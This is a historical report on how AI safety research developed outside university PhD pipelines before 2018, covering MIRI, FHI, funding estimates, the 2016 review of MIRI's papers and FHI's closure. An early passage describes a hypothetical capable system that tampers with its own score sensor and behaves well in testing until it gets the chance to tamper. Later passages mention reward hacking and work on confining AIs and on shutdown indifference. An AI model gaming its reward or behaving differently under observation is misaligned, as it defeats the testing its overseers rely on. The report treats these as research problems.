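# AI safety research outside universities and its missing PhD pipeline before 2018

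## What a PhD pipeline does and what AI safety is said to have lacked

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its boundaries are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple idea that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, and argue that much of what people in the field say does not fit this idea. This report covers the strand concerned with advanced systems that people can no longer control. Within that strand, alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" in 2010, when the usual labels were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI".

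Ordinary machine learning research mostly tries to make a system score better on some measurable task. A safety researcher asks whether the score measures what people wanted. Holden Karnofsky illustrated the difference in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, using a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by maximising the game score. A much more capable system built on the same principle might discover that it could tamper with its own score sensor. It might also behave well in testing simply because it had not yet had the chance to tamper. Better scores would not expose the fault. But testing a remedy requires training learning systems, a skill people mostly picked up in university laboratories.

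A PhD pipeline recruits students into a field, trains them under supervisors and places them as researchers who then train others. Until about 2016, most work on AI safety came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Neither had a regular supply of doctoral students in machine learning.

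### A machine learning doctorate, step by step

A PhD pipeline begins with a department admitting a new group of students every year. Most of them arrive without a fixed topic. The field gets new people on a regular schedule, without anyone having to persuade them one at a time to join.

AI safety had to convert its researchers. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the community spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These can change what a person wants to work on, but they don't give anyone a place in a department for five years. The rare convert who did go through a department found nobody there to guide them. In *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, recalls joining the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013 largely out of worry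 about human extinction. (Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, has been the leading approach in AI since about 2012.) Krueger expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to humanity's replacement, or had not really thought about it, and the last turned out to be mostly true.

A PhD student also needs a supervisor with money. Daniel Dewey (2017) explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that an academic grant often pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. Even keen students therefore have a hard time working on a topic that no grant-holding professor wants. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls a period before language models made alignment respectable when students wanted to work on it and professors called it a waste of time, a conversation that came up half a dozen times at every AI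 conference.

Supervisors also judge students' ideas. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that testing an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell within a meeting whether it is promising. At those rates, a person working alone for five years would test about ten ideas, while a student who brings a supervisor an idea every week would get about 250 opinions. A mentor's opinion is weaker evidence than a finished experiment, but it steers students away from dead ends, and the mentor gives reasons that students can learn to predict.

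The first project is usually somebody else's idea. In well-run laboratories, as Gleave and colleagues describe them, junior students work closely with senior students or postdoctoral researchers before they go off on their own. This is where the dull and essential habits come from:

- running a baseline, meaning an existing or simpler method on the same task, so that an improvement has something to be an improvement on;
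- repeating the experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, in case the first result was luck;
- reporting confidence intervals, which show how far the result might move on another try.

Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, finds these things "remarkably often missing" from the work of safety researchers who had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring. This is one person's impression, and he advocates doctorates. A commenter on the post replied that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods of inference, reward obscure writing and sometimes give students a reason to commit fraud. Gleave accepted much of this but held that students learn the basic skills even under a poor supervisor. That seems right, if limited. A self-taught group may be more honest than a bad laboratory and still have nobody responsible for noticing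 a missing baseline.

A student also gets working code and a share of the laboratory's computers. Before 2018, computers were less of an obstacle than they might seem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that training a language model then took only a handful of GPUs, the chips that perform most deep learning computations, and a university could afford those. A modest nonprofit could afford them too, but it could not as easily provide a nearby colleague who knew why a training run had failed. Universities did not always have enough computing power either. In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a former doctoral student recalls regularly dropping experiments for lack of it.

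Then the student submits a paper to a conference. Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, as Dewey noted. Reviewers with no ties to the student criticize the paper, and acceptance gives the student some standing among people who have never heard of the laboratory. Workshops attached to conferences let people with the same unusual interest find one another.

Safety researchers outside universities often skipped all this. Transformer reports three reasons Krueger had heard from them by 2023: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. With the second reason, they came close to admitting that they had missed a step of training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to suggest that the likely result is a community that relies heavily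 on trust and reputation. People now defend the habit by pointing out that even a fast conference takes about three months. That was a small delay in 2014, when few in the field expected a new frontier model every few weeks.

Internships place students in company laboratories for a few months, where they learn to work with larger systems and meet future employers. A doctorate makes an internship easier to get but is not always required. According to *AI safety researcher career review*, Chris Olah has no degree and entered the field through an internship at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

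The degree then helps its holder get a job, because it lets an employer or a grant panel trust someone they don't know. Gleave and colleagues observe that most people leading research at the industrial laboratories seem to have one. AI safety had few such credentials. Krueger told Transformer that many academics considered the field "very fringe". Such low standing makes professors less willing to take on students in the field.

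In the last step, researchers take on students of their own, which gives a field continuity but is slow. Krueger trained in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to *David Scott Krueger*, a profile from Mila, the institute where they worked. When he gave the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he was an assistant professor at Cambridge with seven doctoral students. He had started in 2013 and became a professor shortly after 2020, so going from student to professor took him seven years or more. A nonprofit can train apprentices faster, but it cannot grant them degrees, and the training stops if the nonprofit closes or changes direction.

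### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The weak form of the claim, which people made at the time, is that AI safety had too few people able to run machine learning experiments. Karnofsky, of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), wrote in 2016 of "fairly little intersection" between the staff of organisations working on AI risk and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* put the number of people in the field with relevant formal training at about a dozen. That figure is hard to take at face value, because the paper's list of relevant subjects runs from machine learning to ethics, mathematics and psychology, and the paper was also arguing that the field was underfunded. It is still believable that the field had few people with relevant training.

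The experimenters that safety organisations lacked mostly had no reason to think about safety. Open Philanthropy's staff asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke to 25. Karnofsky reported that most of them had not spent significant time on the risks of advanced AI, but that there were fewer strong sceptics than the staff had expected.

The strong form of the claim is that AI safety needed its own doctoral programmes to get such people. This is true only if it would not have been enough to hire engineers, persuade people who already had doctorates, or rely on ordinary machine learning doctorates.

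Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, came closest to this view in 2017. Dewey said a research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problem, and workshops where they can meet. Dewey called these "chickens and eggs" because each is hard to get without the others, and thought outside money could supply several at once. But Dewey also thought that academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills, and that finding doctoral students and steering them towards safety early was among the best ways to get experts, even on short notice. This plan was closer to redirecting an existing pipeline than to building a new one.

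Open Philanthropy's own reasons for funding a pipeline were even less specific. Karnofsky listed "pipeline building", through programmes such as fellowships, as one of several kinds of giving. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the funder backed academic research, new institutions and the training of talent from 2015 because the field was so young that few interventions looked obviously right. A funder could support a pipeline for that reason without believing that the lack of one explains the field's past.

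The value of a PhD pipeline depends largely on which people the field lacked. Gleave and colleagues recommend a doctorate for research leads, who can come up with a new line of research, judge it and supervise others on it, but not for most jobs in AI safety. They say someone who wants to be very good at making experiments work will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team. So the case for doctorates is weakest for the people counted in the weak form. The career review that tells Olah's story also describes a researcher who got the job after six weeks of preparation, skipping a doctorate that might have taken six years. That one hire shows the shortcut existed, but not how many people could have used it.

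There is a decent argument that AI safety needed a PhD pipeline of its own. An ordinary doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but Gleave and colleagues say it does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety, unless other people in the programme care about that question. A student sent alone into a standard department might become an excellent experimenter with no sense of which safety experiments were worth running.

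### The empirical turn

Both forms of the claim are meant to explain why AI safety shifted when it did from mathematical and philosophical argument towards experiments on trained systems. This shift, known as the empirical turn, began about 2016, though accounts differ on the exact dates. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, contrast growing experimental work with the "largely theoretical work pre-2014", and credit deep learning with showing what advanced AI might look like. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also places the field's formal beginnings in the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems.

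*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives the pivotal role to a single paper from 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast the philosophers' worries as five technical problems:

- negative side effects, or damage done on the way to a goal;
- reward hacking, or scoring well by a route nobody intended;
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when checking its work is costly;
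- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, or coping with conditions unlike those in training.

A student can build a small test for most of these, and researchers soon did. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy environments that Burden et al. describe, covered side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration, among other problems. Leading algorithms of the time did badly on it. By 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind had jointly published work on training a system from human ratings of its behaviour.

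The turn was gradual at first. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger describes a few years of slow, steady growth and then a surge from 2020, when large language models made alignment commercially valuable. The surge followed the arrival of suitable systems at least as closely as the arrival of students, so doctoral training alone does not easily explain the turn. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found a lot of work that builds and tests algorithms, but it defines the field very broadly and includes topics, such as robust classification, that owe little to worries about losing control. Not everyone made the turn, and MIRI continued its mathematical programme.

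### Timeline

Most of these dates appear in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI, with the aim of building a friendly, self-improving AI.
- 2005: The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute, now under the name MIRI, starts to grow and to separate itself from transhumanism. The wider shift towards a technical research agenda follows in 2014.
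- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a priority, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founds the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
- 2018: Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) announces support for a first class of seven machine learning PhD researchers, from more than 180 applicants.

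## The first homes of AI safety research, 2000 to 2015

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which tried to add up the field's budgets, estimates that MIRI and FHI did almost all the world's work on AI safety in 2014, on about $1.75 million between them. MIRI was funded by donations. FHI was part of a university, but it belonged to the philosophy faculty, which did not train machine learning students.

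### MIRI turns from advocacy to mathematics

MIRI's founders originally planned to build a superintelligent AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to what people now call alignment. Over the next decade, it still put much of its effort into persuading people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a public conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. MIRI also trained people in rational thinking.

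MIRI then dropped both activities and kept only the research. Singularity University took over the summit, and the new Center for Applied Rationality took over the training. MIRI (2013) said one reason for cutting back on outreach was that FHI and a new centre at Cambridge were taking it up with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match".

MIRI focused its research on mathematics rather than philosophy and strategy, partly because mathematicians were easier to find. Few people could do good strategic work on AI risk, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. A mathematician could understand a well-stated problem quickly and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries. As evidence, MIRI noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

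One of these problems was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI system may replace itself with an improved version, but only after proving that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to establish that whatever the new one proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, prevents this when both versions use the same formal system, because a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. Working on this problem took logic and a few good colleagues, and a machine learning laboratory would not have helped much.

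MIRI looked for those colleagues through small workshops, planning for four to eight participants at about $5,000 a workshop. It put off hiring, both because it wanted to learn first which formats produced good mathematics and because it was short of money. MIRI had published little research on "Friendly AI" before 2013, and by its own count in *2013 in Review*, it published about as much that year as in all earlier years combined.

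In March 2014 two workshop participants, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, became full-time researchers at MIRI. Soares recalls in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* attending a first workshop in December 2013 while working at Google and getting a job offer soon afterwards. In about a year as a researcher, Soares wrote a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. No doctoral programme produces researchers that quickly, but workshops are mostly a way to find people who can already do the work. MIRI needed people who were good at mathematics, and universities had already trained them. It could not have found experienced safety experimenters this way, because hardly any existed.

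MIRI grew in 2015, after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had drawn attention to AI safety. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), contributions rose 28% to $1,584,109. About a tenth came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that had just begun making AI safety grants with money from Elon Musk. One anonymous donor gave $219,000, while the investor Peter Thiel stopped giving. *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) planned for an annual budget of $1,825,000 but warned that growth might still speed up or slow down depending on donations. With funding this uncertain, MIRI would have found it hard to promise a student five years of support.

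The research team doubled from three to six during the year, while Soares left research to run the organisation. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) describes the training of the new recruits, and The Org's *Benya Fallenstein* gives Fallenstein's degree. Besides Yudkowsky, the team at the end of 2015 consisted of:

| Researcher | Joined | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | March 2014 | Bachelor's degree in mathematics, Vienna |
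| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | PhD in mathematics, Berkeley; applied machine learning at a company |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Master's degree in computer science, Stanford, including machine learning |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | PhD in mathematics, Berkeley, on algebraic geometry applied to machine learning models |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | PhD in mathematics, UCLA, on combinatorics |

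Three of these five people had studied or used machine learning. But the three doctorates among the five were all in mathematics, and none of the five had spent years in a machine learning laboratory learning to run experiments under a supervisor. MIRI had hired for the research it was doing, and it added a second agenda, on machine learning systems, only in 2016. Outsiders found the mathematics hard to judge, and Open Philanthropy organised a review of five of MIRI's best results that year.

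As a charity, MIRI could pay and host people and publish their work, but it could not admit doctoral students, award degrees or appoint professors, so it drew on researchers at institutions that could. In 2015 it paid seven research associates at various times, most of them based elsewhere, including Stuart Armstrong of FHI. It also took on three interns, held six summer workshops and sponsored a three-week summer programme, where Garrabrant stood out.

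MIRI also planned to pay professors' salaries to visit for the summer, which would have brought in people who supervise students. The plan turned into a three-week series of talks and workshops in 2016, with more than fifty researchers staying for shorter periods. The talks led to useful introductions, but a professor who visits for a few days is unlikely to start a joint research project, let alone put a student on one.

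### FHI's researchers and its missing students

Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of the gift established FHI by paying for a few people to work on big questions about the future for three years, as Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

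Anders Sandberg, an insider, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). According to Sandberg, the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they did some less relevant work to pay the bills, including a European Union project on human enhancement. Amlin, a reinsurance company, later paid FHI to study risks in the insurance industry. Sandberg estimates that between 2005 and 2016 about 60% of FHI's funding came from the school Martin had endowed, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists for these sources total roughly £400,000 a year, but they appear to leave out research grants, such as the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from FLI in 2015.

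AI safety gradually became a research programme at FHI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to human survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. A study group discussed the drafts and produced papers of its own. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey, later of Open Philanthropy, in 2012. So FHI had people, though only a couple, working on the technical problem before MIRI began building its full-time team.

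Most of FHI's early safety work was conceptual, on problems such as how to confine an AI that only answers questions or how to make a system indifferent to being switched off. Experiments came later, largely through Owain Evans, who arrived in 2015. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020) lists a philosophy doctorate from MIT, supervised by a philosopher of science and a machine learning researcher. This was an unusual way to get the right mix of skills, and it required a machine learning researcher willing to supervise a philosophy student.

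The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was starting to draw on people trained in machine learning, a few at a time. Evans ran an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning. FHI's advertisement for interns asked for a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field, so another department had to have trained them first. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists three research interns that year. Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montreal, worked with FHI as an outside consultant and co-wrote a paper with Evans about learning when observing a reward carries a penalty.

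FHI had no doctoral scholarships of its own until 2018, thirteen years after it opened, when it launched a scheme for DPhil students. (DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD.) According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, FHI would fund up to eight students starting in the 2019–20 academic year, in subjects including computer science. FHI could choose only among applicants whom an Oxford department had already accepted, a process that *Open Positions at FHI* also describes. This was a sensible arrangement. Students got money, a desk and company, and a computer science student could train in machine learning in their department and be around people at FHI who cared about safety. Open Philanthropy added $939,263 for more such places in 2020, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*.

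FHI could not easily have hired supervisors either. Sandberg writes that senior appointments from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". A computer science professor would have had to be based in another faculty, and the university's rules made that very hard. FHI's researchers also had no duty to teach. Bostrom thought this protected them from distraction, and it probably helped him write *Superintelligence*, but it also deprived FHI of one of the usual ways academics find students.

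Junior researchers at FHI lacked much of the direction that a good doctoral supervisor provides. In *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy worried that they worked without much attention from a "principal investigator"-type figure, the senior scientist who runs a laboratory and directs its projects. It thought more guidance might help them choose better projects or carry them out better. It also found FHI's skill in machine learning "somewhat limited", though it was pleased with some recent hires. Bostrom had deliberately kept most of his time for his own research. Open Philanthropy thought much of FHI's best work was his and did not consider this unreasonable.

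FHI also had trouble keeping the machine learning researchers it did find. It hired Jan Leike in 2016 and lost him to DeepMind the same year. It did not lose him entirely, because he stayed on as an associate and the two organisations were already holding weekly meetings on technical safety. By then FHI had about 24 people, including associates and support staff, whose work ranged from AI to biotechnology.

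Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, giving the subject a base at another respected university. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set it up and became its founding executive director. Its brief covered threats to human survival in general. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) lists the centre among the groups to which MIRI meant to leave public outreach.

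### Counting the money and the people

Farquhar, who also wrote policy papers with FHI researchers, estimated that spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme.

The count covered organisations that openly aimed to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligent machines. Where AI safety was only part of an organisation's work, Farquhar estimated the share from its list of projects. Farquhar counted money in the year it was spent. FLI awarded its grants in 2015, but universities took months to pass them on, so Farquhar assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The estimate of company spending was the roughest. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety and priced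 each full-time researcher at $300,000 a year.

The cost estimates make the field's growth look larger than it was. Several researchers left MIRI, FHI and other non-commercial employers for DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar notes that such a move could raise a person's estimated cost about tenfold, so the field could appear to grow without gaining anyone.

The definition also affects the claim that two organisations did nearly everything. Farquhar left out computer scientists who worked on checking or controlling software for other reasons, because their relevance was hard to judge and their budgets were hard to find. A professor with ten students working on a useful problem would not be counted unless the professor called the work AI safety. The estimate is therefore good evidence of who was deliberately working on AI safety, but much weaker evidence of how much useful knowledge universities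 already held.

The totals look about right. MIRI's reported 28% growth in 2015 implies that it raised roughly $1.24 million in 2014, which fits a joint budget of $1.75 million if FHI spent only part of its money on AI. Farquhar also gives $1.75 million for MIRI alone in 2016. This is probably a coincidence rather than a mistake, since MIRI had planned to spend slightly more than that.

At the end of 2016, MIRI was the largest technical group in the field, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second, with three to four full-time-equivalent researchers, most of whom had only just joined. Farquhar got this from hiring gossip, not from the company. OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 each. On those figures, the four groups together had between 11 and 14 people.

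Farquhar noticed the shortage of supervisors. MIRI's agenda, which put little emphasis on deep learning, was still the largest coherent research project in the field. For variety, Farquhar wanted more effort to develop principal investigators within the AI community who would take up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and other agendas.

### Why they worked outside computer science

The founders' own explanations are mostly about what they wanted to do, not about being shut out of computer science departments. MIRI's 2013 strategy explains the move to mathematics at length but doesn't mention joining a department or failing to. *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy's record of a discussion with Karnofsky that October, describes Yudkowsky's plan to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, find money for them and hold workshops. The next step was to write up some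 open problems, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

This was a fairly coherent choice, since someone who thinks the main obstacles are in logic and decision theory has little reason to staff a laboratory with people who train neural networks.

Bostrom's reasons were different. He told Ough that he wanted "a little space" for full-time work on big questions, staffed by clever people who could manage without an established method. The institute started at Oxford because he was already in the philosophy faculty there and Martin's money was going to the university. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom also suggested that an odd research institute attracts less ridicule at a university where people still wear gowns. The poem is a joke written thirteen years after the institute started, but it fits Sandberg's account that the institute was designed to protect unusual work from academic fashion.

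Exclusion did play a part, mostly in what these people could get funded or taken seriously. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer topics with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home. FHI began with none of these. AI researchers also doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI's staff responded by attending AI conferences and publishing there, which was reasonable but slow. MIRI had met the same problem outside a university. It said that strategic research got little academic attention because it rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share, and this was one of MIRI's reasons for preferring mathematics.

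Neither founder describes asking a computer science department for a place and being refused, though such a request might well have failed in 2005 or 2010, given what AI researchers thought of the subject. The better-supported explanation for the missing students is that the founders had set out to do something else, in places that suited it. By 2015 the field was less separate from computer science departments, and MIRI had recruited two computer science professors, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, as research advisers.

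### Oxford closes FHI

FHI's worst trouble with its host came after it became well funded. In 2018 Open Philanthropy approved up to £13.4 million over three years, some of it conditional on successful hiring, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. FHI grew to about 40 staff, but Sandberg reports that much of the money went unspent because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and then stopped them. The staff invented a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

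In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough found that negotiation sometimes eased the hiring freeze, but people left and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 and blamed "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement.

Most of this story comes from FHI's side. The university gave Ough only a general statement about reviewing its research structures, and the chair of the faculty declined to comment. But some of FHI's own people have criticised it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its training programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and in his letter accused Bostrom of delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.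 Sandberg also concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Some of the offences were minor. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, and the faculty ended up paying the bill.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email surfaced.

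The quarrels stemmed from a real difference over what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and wanted to hire quickly for topics that might change in a few years. The faculty was used to replacing a teacher with another in the same field, such as ancient philosophy, and had little reason to reorganise itself around FHI's needs.

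A philosophy faculty could house an unusual institute if its work looked enough like philosophy. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, also studied large questions about the future and outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for academics to recognise. A machine learning group would have been harder to fit in, since philosophers would have had to judge its appointments and papers. The freeze came too late to explain the lack of experiments before 2018, but it stopped new researchers from joining FHI's training programme just as FHI had begun to support a regular intake of young people.

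FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent organisation. The rest of the staff also discussed leaving but were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

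## Research without doctoral supervision: the 2016 review of MIRI

Without a university department, MIRI trained newcomers before 2016 through reading lists, short workshops and an online forum. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked a group of researchers to review the work of MIRI's staff. These reviews are the best evidence of what MIRI lost by working without doctoral supervision.

### How a newcomer became a MIRI researcher

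A newcomer usually began by reading alone. In November 2014, MIRI replaced an older list of recommended courses with *A Guide to MIRI's Research* by Nate Soares (MIRI 2014). The guide starts with textbook chapters on set theory, logic and probability, followed by papers on whichever open problem interests the reader. Readers can skip what they know and swap any textbook they dislike. For practical machine learning, Soares recommends an online course, which was probably enough for work he describes as much closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering.

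At the time, people could join mainly by attending a workshop and getting to know the staff, or by solving an open problem from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, an online discussion board, and posting the answer there. Workshops were small and often far apart. The forum was open to more people but hard to follow, because researchers who already understood one another used it to share half-finished results.

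Soares joined MIRI through its December 2013 workshop, after preparing for it alone. As he recounts in *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he had degrees in computer science and economics when he began studying mathematics for MIRI that August. Over eighteen weeks he studied for nearly 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, while working at Google. He read from seven textbooks and finished five. When he could not solve an exercise, he restated the problem in his own words, and if that failed he had a clear question to ask on a mathematics website. MIRI invited him to the workshop for two days, with the option of staying longer if things went well. They did, and he helped Benya Fallenstein find a result about AI systems that build their own successors. MIRI made him a research associate and later hired him. He warned readers that he was only one person. People who read the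 same books and made no progress at a workshop are less likely to have written about it.

The 2015 summer programme, which the Center for Applied Rationality ran for MIRI, had no formal prerequisites. A shorter version was still running in 2019 (*MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*). MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* reports $250,000 from FLI over three years for its research programme, including more workshops. In its *September 2015 Newsletter*, MIRI credited the summer workshops and a record fundraiser for its decision to hire Garrabrant and a second researcher, Mihály Bárász.

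| Step of a doctorate | Closest equivalent at MIRI before 2016 |
|---|---|
| A department admits a group every year | Occasional workshops and, from 2015, a summer programme |
| Students take courses | Newcomers read textbooks on their own |
| A supervisor directs the student for years | Newcomers spend days or weeks with MIRI's staff, and longer if MIRI hires them |
| A senior researcher suggests the first project | Newcomers pick an open problem from the forum |
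| Outside reviewers judge the papers | Other forum members comment, and some papers go to conferences |
| The university awards a degree | MIRI offers a job or an associate's position |

Before hiring people, MIRI mostly selected them for ability they already had. A workshop could show within days that someone was already good at the work, but a promising person who was not ready went home to read more. A doctoral supervisor has years to help such a person improve. New hires at MIRI could learn from colleagues, but Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that most of the research staff were themselves fairly recent hires.

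### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, and the review covered five:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which presents a program that lets a proof-checking system reason about its own proofs, up to a fixed depth;
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and three colleagues, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical links between them;
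- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, which is about learning to predict when the right answers arrive later and later;
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy;
- "logical induction", a result that MIRI had not yet written up.

All but the first concern logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is 7 is already either true or false, so under this assumption its probability must be 1 or 0, even though nobody has worked out the digit. A theory of logical uncertainty should allow a probability of about 1 in 10 while ensuring that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

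Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each written paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. It assigned only one of the eight to the theorem-prover paper because few people had the right background. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential, but Christiano and Daniel Dewey heard a presentation and wrote reviews.

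Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer. The advisors then met for a day with Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, to discuss the quality and relevance of the work.

The questionnaire for outside reviewers, described in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), included a question about how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The sample answers ranged from a month's work by a graduate student to six months' work by one of the few people in the field who could do it.

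### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper as the clear exception. The outside reviewer of that paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away. The reviewer added that universities could train a few more each year but mostly put their effort into more fashionable topics.

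MIRI wrote its most impressive paper with Kumar, an expert in the relevant branch of computer science. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) calls Kumar a major contributor to HOL, the theorem-proving system used in the paper, and says that MIRI submitted the paper mainly because of Kumar's part in it. This is only one paper, but it suggests that MIRI's staff lacked specialist knowledge more than ability.

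The paper on delayed answers had no such expert. In it, a learner has to keep choosing which of several forecasters to trust. If the answer to question *n* arrives after about e^*n* steps, then after *T* steps the learner has seen only about log *T* answers, too few to tell which forecaster is best. The paper therefore adds strong assumptions, chiefly that one forecaster already makes the best possible use of the evidence, and gives an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as that forecaster.

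One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write a correct argument. The second reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. The paper missed one relevant earlier work, misdescribed another, and rebuilt an existing framework with less clear notation.

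Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. He defended the unusual setup but admitted that the notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield". A supervisor from that subfield would probably have caught most of these problems in a first draft.

The reviewers were not always right either. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why the paper had not tried the simplest standard algorithm, and Soares replied that the paper included an example designed to make that algorithm fail. The "day or two" reviewer knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays, but the other reviewer named two papers whose results covered some cases of them.

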